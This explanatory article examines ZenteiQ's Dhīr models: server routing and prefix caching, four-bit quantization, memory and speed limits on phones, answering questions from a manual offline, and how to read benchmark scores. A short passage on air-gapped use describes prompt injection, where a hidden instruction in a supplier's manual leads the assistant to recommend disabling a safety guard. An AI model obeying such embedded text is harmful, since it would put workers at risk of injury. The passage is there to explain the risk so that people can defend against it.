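The slowness came largely from the way ZenteiQ distributed prompts among its servers. It used *round-robin* routing, which sends requests to each server in turn. This works well when all requests take about the same time, but reasoning traces vary greatly in length. In a simplified case, two servers each handle one request at a time, and ten requests alternate between 20 seconds and 2 seconds of work. Round-robin routing sends all five long requests to the same server, which takes 100 seconds while the other finishes in 10. If each request instead went to the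 server with less work left, the batch would take 64 seconds. According to Sugue, ZenteiQ's throughput could vary by as much as half within a single run.

Round-robin routing also made the servers repeat work. Prompts in the same batch shared about 70 to 80 per cent of their text, mainly instructions and task specifications. Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt, a step called *prefill*. During prefill, the server stores numbers for each token in the key-value cache, which attention will need later. In these models, a token's stored numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with exactly the same text, the numbers for that part are identical, so a server that already holds them can skip the calculation. Google Cloud calls this reuse "prefix caching".

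Suppose a batch has 100 prompts of 2,000 tokens each, and the first 1,500 tokens are the same in all of them. Processing every prompt in full would mean 200,000 tokens. A server that keeps the stored numbers for the shared part needs to process only 1,500 + 100 × 500 = 51,500. Round-robin routing spreads the batch across servers, so each one has to process the shared part at least once. A server may have to process it again if prompts from other batches displace the stored numbers from its limited memory.

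ZenteiQ replaced the fixed rotation with Google's GKE Inference Gateway, which routes requests to language-model servers. GKE, or Google Kubernetes Engine, is a service for running programs across many machines. The gateway uses llm-d, an open-source system for running language models on many servers, which reached version 1.0 in October (Lohmeyer and Horgan, 2026, *llm-d 1.0, an open source stack for distributed inference*). For each request, the gateway checks how many requests are waiting at each server and how full the server's key-value cache is. It then chooses a server with spare capacity, preferably one that already holds the beginning of the prompt.

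These measurements are more useful than the ones ordinary routing software relies on. According to Google Cloud's *inference model serving with cross cloud network solution overview*, conventional measures of server load are easy to misread for this kind of work, and queue length and cache use better indicate whether a server can take another job. For example, a chip may look fully busy while its server still has memory for several more requests.

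The two aims can conflict. If the gateway sent every prompt with the same beginning to one server, it would avoid the most repeated processing but create a long queue. It has to compare the processing time saved with the time spent waiting, and sometimes it is faster to process the shared text again on an idle machine.

### From 17 to 69 tokens per second

After the change, ZenteiQ's total throughput rose 4.07-fold, from 16,964 to 69,114 tokens generated per second for every 1,000 accelerators (the chips that run the models), according to Sugue. The increase ranged from 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold across individual groups of servers.

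At the old rate, 1,000 accelerators would have needed 10¹² / 16,964 ≈ 59 million seconds, or about 680 days, to generate a trillion tokens. At the new rate, they need about 168 days. The national pool charges start-ups around ₹65 per GPU-hour. TPU prices may differ, but if ZenteiQ's accelerators cost the same, the price of a trillion tokens would have fallen from about ₹106 crore to ₹26 crore. The old figure is more than the ₹75 crore the government had planned to give the company in its first year. These estimates include tokens in traces that the pipeline later rejects. If half of the text passed the checks, a trillion usable tokens would take about 335 days at the new rate.

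Sugue doesn't break the gain down, and the two explanations don't obviously account for a fourfold gain. The cache hit rate, which normally measures how much prompt text the servers can reuse, rose by 14 percentage points. If it rose from 66 to 80 per cent, about the most that sharing within a batch allows, the share of prompt text left to process would have fallen from 34 to 20 per cent, a cut of about two-fifths. This would speed up prefill but not the writing of the traces, which probably takes longer. If uneven queues cut throughput by up to half at bad moments, evening them out could at most double it. The two improvements may have reinforced each other, since an overloaded server can run out of cache memory and have to redo work, or ZenteiQ may have changed something else at the same time. The measurements are ZenteiQ's own. A product manager at Google Cloud, which sells the gateway,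 repeated them in the article, but searches found no separate account by Google Cloud.

The improved rate is 69 tokens per second for each accelerator, up from 17, compared with about 83,000 for each chip in the training example above. Much of the difference arises because the whole text already exists in training, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once, while a model generating text has to finish each token before it can start the next. The models that write the traces may also be much larger than the one in the training example.

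At this speed, a thousand accelerators running all year would produce about 2.2 trillion synthetic tokens before any rejections, less than a third of the 7.5 trillion in EKA-1's training. Unless ZenteiQ has several thousand accelerators for generation alone, most of a training set that large would probably have to come from other sources.

### The 9B and 35B models

According to Sugue, the bottleneck appeared as ZenteiQ expanded work on the schedules for its 9B and 35B models. Ganesan lists these as the next two sizes in the Dhīr family. The article came out three days after Dhīr's release but doesn't mention Dhīr by name, and the launch reports don't mention synthetic data. ZenteiQ may have used an earlier version of the pipeline for the 2B and 5B models, but no source connects it to their training data. Neither of the larger models has a public release date.

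ZenteiQ also plans to use the gateway in post-training for reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Some of this work would involve numerical solvers. For example, a model might set up a fluid-flow problem, run a solver, read the result and correct its setup over several turns. Each turn adds to the same text, so a server that has kept the earlier turns in memory doesn't have to process them again. If the solver's results also determined the reward, the models would learn from the kind of calculation that Ganesan says language models cannot replace.

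## Running the models offline on phones and isolated computers

ZenteiQ needs data centres to train its models, but a user needs only the parameter file, a program to run it and a device with enough memory. The claim that Dhīr runs offline on phones refers to "tested mobile hardware", according to ANI's launch report on webindia123. How well the models run on a phone depends mainly on how much memory the phone has and how quickly its processor can read that memory.

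### Storing a parameter in four bits

Developers usually train a model with 16 or 32 bits for each parameter. Four-bit quantization allows only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scaling factor. It stores each parameter as a small whole number, which is multiplied by that factor when the model runs.

For example, a block might contain the four parameters 0.42, −1.05, 0.13 and 0.77. A simple method uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and sets the factor so that the parameter furthest from zero becomes 7 or −7. Here the factor is 1.05 / 7 = 0.15.

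| Original | Divided by 0.15 | Stored number | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.80 | 3 | 0.45 |
| −1.05 | −7.00 | −7 | −1.05 |
| 0.13 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.77 | 5.13 | 5 | 0.75 |

A layer multiplies its parameters by its inputs and adds up the products. With inputs of 1, 2, −1 and 1, the original parameters give −1.04 and the restored ones give −1.05. Rounding errors often partly cancel like this, which helps explain why a model still works after software has rounded billions of its parameters.

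One unusually large parameter can make the others in its block less accurate. If the second parameter were −7 instead of −1.05, the scaling factor would be 1, and the other three would become 0, 0 and 1. Smaller blocks limit this loss of accuracy to fewer parameters, but they need more scaling factors, which take up space.

The formula used earlier to check what "2B" counts, parameters × bits / 8, gives the basic file sizes:

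| Model | At 16 bits | At exactly 4 bits | Actual four-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhīr 2B | 4.0 GB | 1.0 GB | 1.21 GB |
| Dhīr 5B (estimates) | 10 GB | 2.5 GB | about 3.0 GB |

The first two columns of sizes are calculated for exactly two and five billion parameters, as in the models' names. The last figure for Dhīr 5B is based on the assumption that its file would be larger than the simple calculation gives, by the same proportion as Dhīr 2B's.

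An excess of 21 per cent is not unusual. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) lists a good four-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model at 18 GB, or about 5.3 bits per parameter. Such files also store scaling factors, and they often keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. Dhīr 2B's file is small for its class. *MiniCPM5-2B GGUF*, a set of compressed versions of another model with about two billion parameters, lists four-bit files of 1.49 to 1.56 GB. The set's two-bit file is 1.04 GB, so halving the nominal number of bits saves only about a third of the space.

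Using fewer bits also reduces accuracy somewhat. *gemma 4 e2b hexagon*, a phone version of a small Google model, reports no statistically significant difference between its eight-bit build and the original on 400 multiple-choice questions. A test of that size could easily miss a loss of a percentage point or two, and four-bit storage is much coarser, with steps between neighbouring values about 18 times as large as at eight bits under the method above. The launch coverage doesn't compare Dhīr 2B's four-bit file with the full-precision model, so phone users can't assume the two perform equally well.

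### What else takes up memory

A device needs more memory than the file size suggests, as both Makhana Mornings and the model developer Nimbus Labs point out. The program that runs the model needs working space for its calculations. It also has to store the conversation, including any documents in it, in the key-value cache. For every token, each attention layer keeps two lists of numbers: a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant this one is, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Most models divide these lists among several "heads". For ordinary attention, the memory is

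2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

A hypothetical model with 24 layers, 4 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 24 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 49,152 bytes of key-value cache for each token. A conversation of 8,192 tokens would take 0.40 GB, and one of 32,768 tokens would take 1.61 GB, more than the whole Dhīr 2B file. Text in a language that the tokenizer splits into many pieces fills the cache sooner.

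If Dhīr 2B resembled the invented model and the software needed another 0.3 GB, an 8,192-token conversation would require about 1.9 GB of RAM (working memory) in total. With the same allowances, Dhīr 5B would require about 3.7 GB. Android and other apps also need memory, which is presumably why PocketLLM, an Android app for running models offline, lists 2 GB of RAM for a model whose file is 0.4 GB.

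The basic version of the HMD Vibe 2 5G, a cheap phone that went on sale in India in May for ₹9,499, has 4 GB of RAM, according to Telecompaper's *HMD debuts Vibe 2 5G smartphone in India*. Dhīr 2B might fit if the user closed other apps, but Dhīr 5B almost certainly would not. Both should fit comfortably on the 12 GB phones in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, an independent comparison of small models. The comparison allows up to 8 GB for the compressed model and a stored conversation of about 8,000 tokens.

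### Why reading memory limits the speed

When a phone writes an answer, fetching the parameters from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The processor has to fetch them again for every token, because the fast memory inside the chip is far too small to hold them. The memory's *bandwidth*, the amount of data it can deliver per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / data read per token

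A phone that reads 50 GB per second (a round figure for illustration) and must read all 1.21 GB for each token could generate at most 50 / 1.21 ≈ 41 tokens per second.

Dhīr should have a higher ceiling because it is a mixture of experts. If 40 per cent of its parameters were active, the phone would read about 0.48 GB per token, and the ceiling would rise to about 103 tokens per second. Long conversations reduce this advantage because attention also has to read the stored keys and values. With the 0.40 GB from the earlier example, the ceiling falls to about 31 tokens per second for a dense model and 56 for the mixture of experts, which is then 1.8 times as fast instead of 2.5.

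Real phones fall short of the ceiling. dispatchAI, which publishes models for Android, measured 27.9 tokens per second for a one-billion-parameter model on a phone with a Snapdragon 865 chip. The model's file is 656 MB, so if the phone read all of it for every token, it was reading about 18 GB per second. At that rate, the phone would run Dhīr 2B at about 15 tokens per second if it read the whole file for each token, and faster if it read only some of the model's experts. The test's published output is a single word, "Paris", and such a short test doesn't show how fast the model runs once the phone heats up and slows its chip to cool down.

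Bandwidth matters less for reading a prompt, because the model processes many tokens with each fetch of the parameters, so arithmetic speed becomes the main limit. Artificial Analysis therefore times both steps together, reading a 1,024-token prompt and writing a 256-token response. If a phone read 200 tokens per second and wrote 15, reading would take about 5 seconds and writing about 17. An application that puts several pages of a manual into every prompt would make the user wait longer for the first word.

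### The phones that ZenteiQ tested

The launch coverage leaves out which phones ZenteiQ used for testing, how fast the models run, how much memory and battery they use, and which software formats the company offers.

The file format determines which apps can open the model. PocketLLM uses either GGUF files, which run in the open-source program llama.cpp, or files for Google's MediaPipe. Even if ZenteiQ supplies GGUF files, llama.cpp needs code for the model's design, including its router. Other builds are made for one family of chips, as the Gemma build is for Qualcomm's processors. By 27 July, its developers had verified the prompt-reading part of the eight-bit version on two generations of chip, but had not yet verified the answer-writing part on the newer one. A description such as "tested mobile hardware" could omit gaps in testing like these.

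A rough calculation suggests that answering occasional questions would use little of a phone's battery. Artificial Analysis puts phones in a class of devices that draw 2 to 20 watts. If a phone draws 10 watts while writing 200 tokens at 15 per second, the answer takes about 13 seconds and uses about 133 joules. A typical 5,000 mAh battery stores about 69,000 joules, so each answer would use about 0.2 per cent of a charge. Continuous use at 10 watts would drain the battery in less than two hours.

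### The weaknesses that ZenteiQ acknowledges

ZenteiQ is fairly frank about the models' weaknesses on its product page, as summarised by Makhana Mornings. The models handle only text, so other software has to convert any manual that consists of scanned pages, and any wiring diagrams will be lost.

The page also lists weak recall of unsupported facts, which is expected in models this small. As an illustrative amount, a trillion tokens of English take up roughly 4,000 GB as plain text, over 3,000 times the size of the Dhīr 2B file. The model can't keep most of the details in that much text, and it is unlikely to retain a rare one, such as the tightening torque for a bolt on an uncommon pump.

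The bigger danger is that the model may answer anyway. Its training text contains many sentences that give a number for a torque, so "45 newton-metres" may be a likely continuation whether or not it is right for this bolt. A wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, so ZenteiQ advises using authoritative references and human review when the answer has consequences.

### Answering from a maintenance manual

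Document-grounded software supplies the reference material automatically. Makhana Mornings gives the example of a factory assistant that answers from an approved maintenance manual. Suppose the manual is 400 pages long and covers two hydraulic presses, the H-200 and the H-250, and a technician asks, "How often should I change the hydraulic filter on the H-250?"

At 500 words a page and 1.4 tokens per word, the manual comes to about 280,000 tokens, far too many to put into every prompt. The software therefore splits it in advance into roughly 930 passages of about 300 tokens and labels each with its section and page number. The passages often overlap slightly, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them.

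Next, the software *indexes* the passages so that it can search them. It can index the words themselves, or use a second, smaller model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. That model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a question about "changing" a filter can match a passage about "replacing" one.

When the technician asks the question, the software turns it into an embedding too and *retrieves* the closest passages. A common measure multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, after scaling every list to length one. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), the scores might be:

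| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| H-250 filter schedule | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| H-250 pump inspection | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| Warranty terms | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

The software then puts the best few passages into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction to use only those passages and cite the section. The model can answer by copying a fact from the passages, which is much easier than recalling it from training. For example, it might write, "Every 250 operating hours (section 7.3)."

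The assistant should decline when the manual doesn't contain the answer. The software can refuse when even the highest-scoring passage falls below a threshold. This catches a question about the canteen menu, but not one about the H-250's filter supplier, because the filter schedule would score well even though it doesn't list a supplier. For such questions, the prompt also has to tell the model to reply that the manual doesn't give the answer, and the model has to follow that instruction.

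Most of the work of answering questions about documents offline happens outside the language model. *baarali-edge-2b*, by Benewende-dev, describes an offline assistant for West African companies that runs on laptops with 8 GB of memory and answers questions about contracts, invoices and staff policies, with citations. Its model is an unmodified copy of a compressed two-billion-parameter Qwen model. Someone who downloads Dhīr likewise gets only the model that writes the answers, and still needs software to split, index and search the documents.

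### How document-grounded answers go wrong

The search can return the wrong passage. The two presses have nearly identical filter instructions, and the H-200's passage might score 0.97 while the correct one, for the H-250, scores 0.96. If the H-200's passage gives an interval of 500 hours, the model may repeat it with a correct citation, and the technician will leave the filter in twice as long as he should. Splitting a manual into passages can cause the same error if it separates a table from the heading that names the machine. A question in Tamil about an English manual adds another risk because the embedding model has to match meanings across languages.

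The model can also fail to use the right passage when the prompt includes it. If 1,000-hour intervals were common in its training text, it may write 1,000 even though the prompt contains 250. It may also miss a condition, such as a shorter interval for dusty workshops, when the prompt is long and the condition comes several sentences after the number.

In other cases the manual has no answer and the model invents one. If asked for the reset code after a fault the manual doesn't cover, it might produce a believable four-digit number. Whether it declines to answer depends on how well it follows instructions, which ZenteiQ has evaluated only in English. A factory that wants answers in Kannada would need to do its own testing of whether the model declines in that language.

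These failures need different fixes, so a useful test records the passages found as well as the answers. If the search finds the right passage for 90 of 100 questions, and the model uses it correctly in 90 per cent of those cases, 81 answers are right and properly grounded. A better language model could fix at most nine of the others, and the remaining ten need a better search. The test should also include questions the manual can't answer, to detect an assistant that always replies.

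One simple check is for a program to reject any answer containing a number that doesn't appear in the retrieved passages. This would catch the 1,000-hour interval and the invented reset code, but not the 500 hours from the wrong press. The technician can catch that error if the screen shows the original passage and its heading beside the answer. For a job such as releasing hydraulic pressure, where a mistake could injure someone, he should follow the manual and use the assistant only to find the page.

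### What local use does for privacy and security

Users who run a model on their own device don't have to send their questions and documents to another company's servers. Ganesan made this point to IANS, citing privacy, security and accessibility. A hospital or defence workshop that can't send its records to a cloud service could still use a local model, which would also keep working if the internet connection failed.

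The privacy benefit of running the model offline depends on the surrounding application. An app can run the model locally and still upload usage records, back up conversations to the cloud or fetch web pages. A stolen, unlocked phone exposes whatever the app has saved. On a shared machine, if the search software doesn't apply the original folders' access rules, a worker could ask about a colleague's salary and get an answer from a personnel file.

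An *air-gapped* system is kept physically or logically separate from the internet and other outside networks. It is more isolated than a phone in flight mode, which can reconnect at any time. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the launch, said that models able to run on air-gapped systems would allow far more use of AI within enterprises, where in his view it "hasn't really taken off".

An air gap makes it much harder for an outsider to break in or for data to leak out, but harmful material can still arrive in a file. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a supplier's manual for the assistant to recommend switching off a safety guard. The model receives the manual and its real instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Isolation does not prevent this or correct the model's ordinary errors. An assistant that can only display text is safer in this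 respect than one that can also operate machinery.

### Getting corrections to an isolated model

With open weights, each user keeps a separate copy of the model, which stays the same until someone changes it. This helps a factory that has carefully tested one version. But while a cloud provider can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, ZenteiQ can't repair or withdraw a faulty copy on an isolated computer, and probably won't know that the copy exists.

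Errors in the documents are easier to fix because the model doesn't have to change. If the manufacturer shortens the H-250's filter interval to 200 hours, an administrator brings in the new page, deletes the old passages and indexes the new ones. If the administrator forgets to delete the old passages, the search might return either the old interval or the new one.

Fixing a fault in the model itself may require new weights, which someone has to download on a connected computer and check for authenticity. Developers often publish a *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole file, and Nimbus Labs lists one beside its downloads. If even one bit of the file has changed, the recalculated hash will almost certainly differ. The check is only as trustworthy as the source of the published hash, since an attacker who could replace the file on a website might replace the hash too.

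The administrator then scans the file for malware and carries it across on approved media, such as a USB drive reserved for the purpose. Before installing it, she should rerun the factory's own test questions, because a new version can fix one fault and introduce another. She should also keep the old version in case that happens. The same steps apply to security updates for the program that runs the model. Staff also have to carry problem reports out by hand, and they must remove confidential details before sending an example to ZenteiQ.

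## Reported benchmark results in coding, mathematics and science

Searches in early December found no benchmark scores for Dhīr 2B or Dhīr 5B from ZenteiQ or an independent tester. Some results probably exist, since ZenteiQ's product page mentions an evaluation of instruction-following, according to Makhana Mornings. The company may have posted figures there or on AIKosh, and its evaluation tools should help outsiders run the same tests. Results for other models give some idea of what to expect from Dhīr and of how easily such scores can mislead.

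### How a coding test works

HumanEval, a common coding benchmark, has 164 short Python problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program tests the function on prepared inputs. The model gets credit only if the function passes every test.

An invented problem in this style asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or "None" if there isn't one. A model might write:

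`return sorted(xs)[-2]`

This function sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item. For the list 3, 9, 5 it returns 5, which is correct. For 9, 9, 5 it returns 9 instead of 5, and for a list that contains only 7 it crashes. A benchmark that tested only the first list would give this faulty function full credit.

HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but about 80 times as many checks, to catch faulty code that the original checks miss. Soket AI reports that EKA-1 scored 95.1 per cent on HumanEval and 89.6 per cent on HumanEval+. These scores correspond to 156 and 147 problems solved, so nine of its functions passed the original checks but failed the stricter ones. MBPP, another set of short Python problems, has a stricter version called MBPP+.

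Qwen3.5-2B, a dense model with about two billion parameters, is the closest model to Dhīr 2B with published scores on all four tests. *Noema 2B*, the page for a version of Qwen3.5-2B that another developer trained further, gives results for both versions. The table shows both, along with two much larger models from Soket AI's comparison.

| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Source |
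|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 / 2 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 60.6 | 48.4 | *Noema 2B* |
| Noema-2B | 2 / 2 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 50.0 | *Noema 2B* |
| EKA-1 | 26.3 / 3.6 | 95.1 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 75.1 | Soket AI |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 26 / 4 | 34.8 | 33.5 | 95.5 | 82.8 | Soket AI |

Qwen3.5-2B wrote a correct function for about two in five HumanEval problems. If Dhīr 2B performed similarly, a user would have to check every function before relying on it. The problems are also much easier than most engineering work, since each needs only a few lines of code and no knowledge of an existing program. A model with a good HumanEval score may still be unable to set up a fluid-flow simulation.

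Gemma's HumanEval score is suspicious because it is lower than that of a model with a thirteenth as many parameters, yet Gemma has the highest MBPP score of the eight models that Soket AI compared. GLM-4.7-Flash has a similar gap, with 41.5 on HumanEval and 88.9 on MBPP. The most likely cause is the test setup. HumanEval gives the model an unfinished function, and a model trained for conversation may reply with an explanation or start the function again, so the marking software may extract the wrong part of the reply. EKA-1 has the highest HumanEval score of the eight, but this ranking means less if the setup lowered some of the other models' scores.

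The number of attempts matters too. Developers write "pass@1" for the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and "pass@5" for the share that it solves at least once in five. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance on the other half. Its pass@1 is 30 per cent. Its pass@5 is

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49.5 per cent

The higher figure is useful if a program can pick out the correct attempt, but pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who wants one answer from a model running on a phone.

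### Mathematics, science and instructions

GSM8K tests school arithmetic with word problems. A typical question might be: "A workshop packs 12 crates an hour for 3 hours, then 8 crates an hour for 2 hours. Each crate holds 6 pumps. How many pumps does it pack?" The workshop packs 12 × 3 + 8 × 2 = 52 crates, or 52 × 6 = 312 pumps. MATH-500 has 500 harder problems from mathematics competitions.

The marking program normally checks only the final answer, and it might reject "three hundred and twelve" because it isn't written in digits. Some programs use algebra software to recognise equal answers such as 1/2 and 0.5. On GSM8K, the eight models in Soket AI's comparison all scored between 87.0 and 95.1, so the test no longer separates models of that size very well. It may still help compare models as small as Dhīr 2B.

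Tests of scientific knowledge are often multiple-choice. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in physics, chemistry, engineering, law and other subjects, usually with ten options each. The earlier problem about heat passing through a wall would suit this format well, with 60 watts per square metre as the right option and 2.4 as a wrong one.

A model gets some of these questions right by guessing. If it knows a share K of the answers and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, its expected score is

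score = K + (1 − K)/m

Qwen's developers report a score of 55.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-2B on MMLU-Pro, according to *hito 2b*, a page for a model based on it. With ten options, that corresponds to K ≈ 0.50. A model with the same K would score about 63 per cent on a test with four options, so a higher percentage on an easier format doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The formula is a simplification, since a model can often rule out some options without knowing the answer.

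For ZenteiQ, the MMLU-Pro scores for physics, chemistry and engineering would be more informative than the overall score. They would still leave out much of an engineer's work, such as choosing suitable assumptions or noticing that a simulation has gone wrong.

IFEval tests instruction-following with about 500 prompts that contain rules a program can check. For example, a prompt might ask for a description of a pump in exactly three bullet points with no commas. Under the strict scoring that Soket AI used, the model gets credit only if it obeys every rule in the prompt. The program doesn't check whether the description is true, so a model could do well on IFEval and still invent a filter interval that isn't in the manual. It isn't clear whether ZenteiQ used IFEval or another test.

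### One model, three scores

Qwen3.5-2B has at least three reported MMLU-Pro scores, which span 13.6 points. Its developers report 55.3 per cent when it answers directly and 66.5 per cent when it "thinks", or writes out long reasoning before answering. *Noema 2B* lists 52.9 per cent for the same model, from a test that put five worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Thinking mode makes an even bigger difference to instruction-following, raising Qwen3.5-2B's IFEval score from 61.2 to 78.6 per cent. Dhīr could look much better or worse than Qwen depending on which of these scores ZenteiQ chose.

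Thinking also takes time on a phone. At 15 tokens per second, the speed estimated earlier for Dhīr 2B on an older phone, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than two minutes. A score achieved with that much reasoning is relevant to someone checking a calculation, but much less relevant to a technician who needs a quick answer. Results tables should therefore list answer lengths alongside scores.

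The best way to compare two models is to run both with the same prompts, limits and scoring software. *Noema 2B* warns that its coding scores are not directly comparable with other results on the same page because they come from different testing software. Placing figures from Qwen's and MiniCPM's own pages beside Dhīr's would create the same problem.

### Which differences could be chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. A model may do slightly better or worse on this sample than it would on a very large number of similar questions. If it gets a share p of n questions right, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

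SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50 per cent on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/164) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The score falls within two standard errors of the model's underlying rate about 95 per cent of the time, so a score of 50 per cent is compatible with an underlying rate of about 42 to 58 per cent.

The difference between two models is less certain still, because both scores can be off. Its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and a difference of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be chance alone. The following table applies this to Qwen3.5-2B and Noema-2B, assuming that Noema's developer used all of MMLU-Pro:

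| Test | Questions | Change from Qwen3.5-2B to Noema-2B (points) | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | +14.7 | 5.4 | +2.7 |
| MBPP | 378 | +2.9 | 3.5 | +0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | −1.8 | 0.6 | −2.8 |

The 14.7-point gain on HumanEval is probably real, but the gain on MBPP could easily be due to chance. The extra training probably also reduced the model's general knowledge slightly. Its MMLU-Pro score fell by only 1.8 points, a result *Noema 2B* describes as "essentially flat", but the test is so large that this loss is at least as unlikely to be due to chance as the HumanEval gain.

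EKA-1's lead on HumanEval is weaker evidence. The runner-up, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 90.9 per cent, 4.2 points lower. The standard error of that difference is 2.8 points, so the lead is only 1.5 standard errors.

Very small tests are unreliable even when the tester treats both models alike. *hito 2b* compares its model with others using 20 runs per benchmark. If each run is one question, the standard error at 50 per cent is about 11 points for a single score and 16 for the difference between two scores. A tester needs about 800 questions to distinguish two models that score around 50 per cent and are five points apart.

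The formula covers only the error that comes from the choice of questions. It leaves out errors from a badly designed prompt or a faulty marking program, which adding more questions would not remove.

### Leaked questions and favourable choices

HumanEval and GSM8K have been online since 2021, and many websites contain copies of their questions and answers. If a developer collects those pages for training, the model may remember answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model would solve 40 per cent of a test unaided, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions. Its score becomes

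0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46 per cent

Developers can search their training text for exact copies of test questions, but this misses translations and paraphrases. Test questions can also enter less obviously through synthetic data, because a language model that has memorised a benchmark may write a close copy when asked for a new problem. ZenteiQ uses language models to write reasoning data for its larger models, so its technical report should explain how it screens that data for test questions. The same applies to Dhīr if its training included synthetic text.

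Outsiders can look for leakage without seeing the training data. They could change the workshop's 12 crates to 14, which makes the answer 348, and do the same for a few hundred other questions. A model should score about the same on the new versions if it works out its answers, and lower if it relies on memory. Testers can also write new questions, since nothing written after 3 November 2026 can have been in the training data of the Dhīr models released that day.

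A developer can also mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. OpenBMB's comparison of its MiniCPM5-2B with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about one and a half times as many parameters, shows how much the choice of subject matters. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* lists the number of tests that each model won:

| Type of task | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
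|---|---|---|
| Code reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 0 | 5 |
| Long documents | 1 | 3 |
| Tool use | 3 | 0 |
| Coding agents | 1 | 2 |
| Search agents | 3 | 0 |
| General agents | 4 | 0 |

MiniCPM5-2B wins 20 tests to 14 overall, but that score depends on which tests OpenBMB chose to publish. The model wins 8 to 0 on code reasoning and tool use, and loses 8 to 1 on general knowledge and long documents. For a factory that wants answers from long manuals, the long-document results matter more than the total, and the same would be true of a results table for Dhīr.

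In Soket AI's comparison of eight models, EKA-1 has the lowest IFEval score, at 72.6 per cent, and the second-lowest scores on GSM8K and MATH-500. The company points out that most of the other models had gone through reinforcement learning, which EKA-1 had not.

A third choice is which version of a model to release. Developers often save many versions during training and release the one that scores best. If ten versions were equally good and their errors on HumanEval were independent, the best score would on average be about 6 points above the true rate by luck. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

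### The small models that Dhīr has to compete with

Artificial Analysis (2026) combines results from several tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. On 7 September, MiniCPM5-2B scored 15, the highest of any open-weight model with fewer than four billion total parameters. Granite 4.2 3B was next in that group, with 11. Ling 3.0 Tiny scored 16 but has about three times as many parameters as MiniCPM5-2B.

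MiniCPM5-2B is the obvious model to compare with Dhīr 2B because both handle only text, have an Apache 2.0 licence and use similar amounts of memory. MiniCPM5-2B is somewhat larger, with 2.6 billion parameters and four-bit files about a quarter larger than Dhīr 2B's. Qwen3.5-4B is a closer match for Dhīr 5B.

Speed matters as well as memory in this comparison, because MiniCPM5-2B is dense and Dhīr is a mixture of experts. If Dhīr 2B had 0.8 billion active parameters, as in the invented example earlier, it would do about a third as much arithmetic per token as MiniCPM5-2B. A slightly lower score might then be a reasonable trade for faster answers. A fair comparison therefore needs two other models, one that takes up as much memory as Dhīr 2B and one that runs as fast on the same phone.

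MiniCPM5-2B is also a reasoning model, so it may write many more tokens before it answers. A fast model that writes 1,000 tokens can take longer to answer than a slow one that writes 100. Tests on a phone should measure the time to a complete answer as well as tokens per second.

### Testing the file that runs on the phone

Developers often test a model at 16 bits per parameter, while phone users are more likely to run a four-bit version. *SvelteBench Visualization*, which ranks models on tasks in the web framework Svelte, includes both kinds for one model, Inkling-2-Mini. It scored 97.8 per cent when run by a cloud service and 94.4 per cent when a four-bit version ran locally.

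This is weaker evidence of a loss than it appears. Most scores in the ranking differ by multiples of about 1.1 points, which suggests that each model made 90 attempts. If so, the four-bit version failed five times and the other twice, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors. The two versions may also have run with different settings. Inkling-2-Mini has 26 billion parameters, and smaller models usually lose more from quantization, so its result is a poor guide to Dhīr 2B.

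ZenteiQ could measure the loss more precisely by giving the full and four-bit versions of Dhīr the same questions and looking at where they disagree. Suppose the full model solves 64 of the 164 HumanEval problems and the four-bit version solves 60. If these are treated as separate samples, the difference of 4 problems has a standard error of about 8.8. But if both versions solve the same 56 problems, the full model alone solves another 8 and the four-bit version alone solves another 4, so the standard error is only about √(8 + 4) ≈ 3.5. A difference of 4 could still be chance, but the paired test would detect a much smaller loss than the unpaired one.

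### What an English score leaves unknown

ZenteiQ tested instruction-following only in English, so its results don't show whether Dhīr replies in Kannada when asked, keeps to a required format in Tamil or declines to guess in Hindi. A model may understand a question in one of these languages but answer in English, which would be little help to a user who doesn't read English.

An English test needs more than translation to work in Indian languages. IFEval includes instructions to write entirely in capital letters, which Devanagari, Tamil and Kannada don't have. Word limits also need adjusting for languages with long compound forms, such as Tamil. Fluent speakers would have to write or check the questions, including some in Latin letters.

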